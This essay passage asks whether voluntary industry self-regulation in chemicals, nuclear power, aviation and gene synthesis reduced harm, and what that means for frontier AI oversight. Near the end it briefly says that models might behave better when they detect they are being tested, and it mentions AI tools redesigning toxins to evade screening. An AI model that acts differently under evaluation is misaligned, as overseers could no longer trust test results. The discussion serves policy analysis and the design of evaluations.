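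The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much better result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* examined 304 accidents that each killed at least one worker or sent at least three to hospital. Members had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year and non-members had 1.12, but members may have run more dangerous plants to begin with. To correct for this, the economists used an instrument, the share of a company's toxic emissions that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to cut those emissions anyway could join at little extra cost, and the filters it installed would do little to prevent falls or explosions. With this correction, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent.

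This estimate is encouraging but fragile. It implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the rate of non-members. If the programme had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero between 5 and 10 per cent of the time. The economists found no clear effect on fatal accidents alone. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

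The programme could still have worked for accidents and failed for pollution, because the two cost companies different amounts. An accident damages equipment and leads to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can often prevent one by giving safety more attention, and a yearly report signed by the chief executive may be enough to get them to do so. Cutting pollution tends to require expensive new equipment, and the law did not cover some of the chemicals, so a company might save nothing by emitting less of them. Someone who says that a voluntary programme "improved safety" should therefore say which harm fell and whether companies would have saved money by reducing it anyway.

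Critics had long blamed the lack of outside checks, and from 2005 the association required members to be certified by independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

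The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. As Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in a draft of the emissions study, a company had to show that it had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the programme set no limit on emissions. Government rules also expanded to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002, which left certification less to add. The benefit for accidents may have faded even before 2002. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, repeated the accident analysis for 1995 to 2010 and no longer found a significant reduction. They suggest that only the early members benefited, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

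### Nuclear power: inspections by rivals, with a regulator behind them

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The institute describes its methods in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies inspects each plant against standards that often go beyond the law. The institute has a yearly budget of about $110 million, and it expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025.

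Each plant receives a numerical rating, and the inspectors brief the company's chief executive in person. In the 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees described how the institute's president showed a room full of chief executives each company's latest rating, by name. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, every member attends the institute's annual conference. An executive whose plant does badly must therefore face people whose own plants might have to close if that plant has a serious accident.

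Poor ratings can embarrass members, and ratings also affect what members pay for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer receives the inspection reports. If a company doesn't respond, the institute can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and then suspend its membership. The institute must also make sure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, hears about any breach of federal rules. By 2000, according to King and Lenox, the institute had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

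The safety record since then is good. The United States has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island, and between 2007 and 2023 the NRC counted only two events at commercial reactors serious enough to report to Congress as "abnormal occurrences", an electrical fire and a failed cooling valve. Oversight has also failed at times. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither the NRC nor the institute had noticed in time.

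How much the institute contributed to this record is hard to tell because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. After the same accident, the NRC ordered plants to prepare better emergency procedures, and operators have since gained decades of experience. They also had a financial reason to improve. The institute's Jeff Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Camacho mentions a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which the institute's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns, but that result depends on the model's assumptions. A better test would be to check whether plants improved faster after a bad rating than similar plants that narrowly avoided one. Outsiders cannot run this test because the institute keeps the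 ratings secret to encourage staff to speak frankly to inspectors.

A group of non-members may now be forming. Camacho found only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactor designs in the institute's programme for reactor suppliers. But these companies' reactors are smaller and use different technology, so a difference in accidents would not show the effect of membership. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls the institute's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans such as reducing the NRC's own inspections. Fewer NRC inspections could weaken the institute, because companies cooperate with it partly to avoid trouble with the regulator.

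### Aviation: choosing measures from past crashes

The crashes of ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800 in 1996 killed 340 people. Soon afterwards the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which aimed to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years.

The team begins with a type of accident, such as a crew flying a working aircraft into a mountain because they don't know where they are. Specialists read investigators' reports on past cases, list what went wrong at each step, and propose measures that could have stopped the sequence. For each measure, they estimate how many of those accidents it would have prevented and how practical it is. A warning device that would have prevented eight crashes out of ten will usually rank above a training course that would have prevented three, unless the device costs far more. The members then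 carry out the measures the team selects, and the team monitors their progress.

The FAA reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It attributed the fall to the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. These causes overlap. For example, the team promoted cockpit systems that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground, but the FAA also made them compulsory, with a 2005 deadline for existing aircraft.

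Worldwide trends give a rough idea of what would have happened anyway. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT found in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight had roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. If American airlines had only followed that trend, their risk would have fallen by 50%, but it fell by 83%. The other 33 percentage points would have to come from the team, American regulation and luck. Luck could account for much of the difference, since a single crash can dominate a year's figures.

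Aviation is still one of the better cases for collaboration, because the measures came from the causes of real accidents and people can count the deaths. But collecting data does not guarantee that anyone will use it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the same airport since October 2021.

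### Science: a pause that held and a screen with holes

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for instance, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions that matched the risk, but that some experiments were still too dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their conclusions into guidelines in 1976.

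As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. It lasted only seven months, the field was small, many of the laboratories depended on the same public funder, and few people stood to lose money by waiting. The guidelines came under more strain once commercial interest grew. In 1977 it emerged that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, had used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH certified it.

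The absence of an epidemic after the pause is not evidence that the pause prevented one. Scientists soon decided that the dangers were smaller than they had feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules at the end of the 1970s. Everyone paused, so there is also no comparison group. Asilomar clearly improved governance by creating a system for reviewing risky experiments that still exists, but nobody can show that it reduced harm.

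A customer could build a virus from DNA that companies make to order. In 2009 several of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check each order for dangerous sequences and to check who is buying. The consortium says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, so a customer they refuse can still try companies outside it.

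The checks have also failed. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

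The Microsoft project shows how to measure a reduction in risk without waiting for an attack. The researchers ran the same test before and after the repair, so they could tell what the repair had changed. The result applies only to companies that screen their orders and have installed the new software.

### What reviews of voluntary programmes find

Responsible Care is one of many voluntary environmental programmes, and studies of the others have had mixed results. In 1991, the US government asked companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half under its 33/50 programme. Li and colleagues list four studies that found the programme reduced pollution, but other researchers found no such effect. There was no evidence that American ski resorts in a voluntary programme did better than those outside it.

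Some of the most favourable results concern ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits. According to Vidovic and colleagues, the two most systematic studies found that certified plants cut their pollution more than other plants did. But outside certification evidently isn't enough by itself, since the later Responsible Care audits followed the same model and had no clear effect.

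Reviews of many studies are fairly discouraging. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited a collection of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, and concluded in 2007 that voluntary programmes have real but modest effects, generally around 5 per cent. In 2008 Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled earlier studies and found that participants on average improved no more than non-participants, and that programmes in which companies monitored themselves did worst.

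These reviews mostly concern pollution, which often does little harm to the companies that cause it. A voluntary programme may work better against accidents that would also hurt the company. Even so, it is sensible to assume at first that a new programme will have a modest effect, and anyone who claims a large effect should have a comparison to support it.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

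In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. They also tend to have impartial checks and a way to revise their rules. Together with the cases above, this suggests five conditions to look for.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
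|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Nuclear inspectors judge how a plant performs; Responsible Care's auditors mainly judged management systems | Partly met: evaluators have started work inside Anthropic and are starting at OpenAI, with limits on what they can see or publish |
| Sanctions | Inspection results affect nuclear operators' insurance rates; Responsible Care expelled nobody in its first decade | Mostly missing: the White House accord has no penalties, though some state and EU rules carry fines |
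| A regulator in reserve | The NRC can close a plant and the FAA can ground an aircraft | Partly met: the EU and some states can enforce rules, but Congress has passed no law on frontier AI |
| Shared reputation | One nuclear accident can turn the public against every operator | Partly met: the public worries about the whole industry, but customers can switch to a rival |
| Measurable accidents | Investigators count plane crashes and serious chemical accidents in a consistent way | Not met: nobody has comparable counts for each company |

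Shared reputation is the easiest condition to overestimate. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries the public distrusts as a whole, and AI now fits that description. But an AI company can gain customers within days of a rival's accident, whereas nuclear operators had little reason to welcome one another's failures. In 1979 most power companies had a local monopoly, so a company in Ohio could not take over the customers of Three Mile Island's owner. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, also points out that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, which encourages free-riding.

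Frontier AI looks more like the chemical industry in the 1990s than like nuclear power, because it has many written promises, some outside checks and few penalties. New evaluators and laws could change that within a year or two.

### What AI incident data can show so far

Several organisations already collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies largely on news stories, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically searches the news. In 2027 California is due to publish its first anonymised summary of the incidents that developers report under SB 53.

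These sources show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled from about 100 million to 300 million. If AI use as a whole had grown that fast, incidents per user would have fallen by nearly half. Journalists were also paying more attention to AI, so they may have reported a larger share of incidents. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the count whether AI became safer or more dangerous.

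Comparing companies is even harder, partly because a famous developer's mistakes are more likely to reach the news. Definitions of an incident also differ. A database might record the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a large group of agents, as one incident, and count a single piece of bad advice from a chatbot the same way. If a criminal uses several models in one attack, it may be impossible to tell which developer's safeguards failed. California's anonymised summaries will not solve these problems, because researchers need to know which companies had signed an agreement.

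The number of companies is also very small. The chemical accident study had 23,780 yearly observations of plants and still produced an uncertain result, while the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would provide only 90 yearly observations in a decade. Researchers will probably have to measure risk instead of harm, such as how many times a model breaks its operator's rules per million tasks, or how many hours an expert needs to get past its safeguards.

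A government institute could run such tests on every major developer's models twice a year, using the same methods and keeping some questions secret. Testing would need to start before the next agreement takes effect and include companies that refuse to sign. The tests would not cover every danger, and models might behave better when they detect that they are being tested. But the tests would give researchers figures for members and non-members from before and after the agreement, which no one yet has for any agreement on frontier AI.
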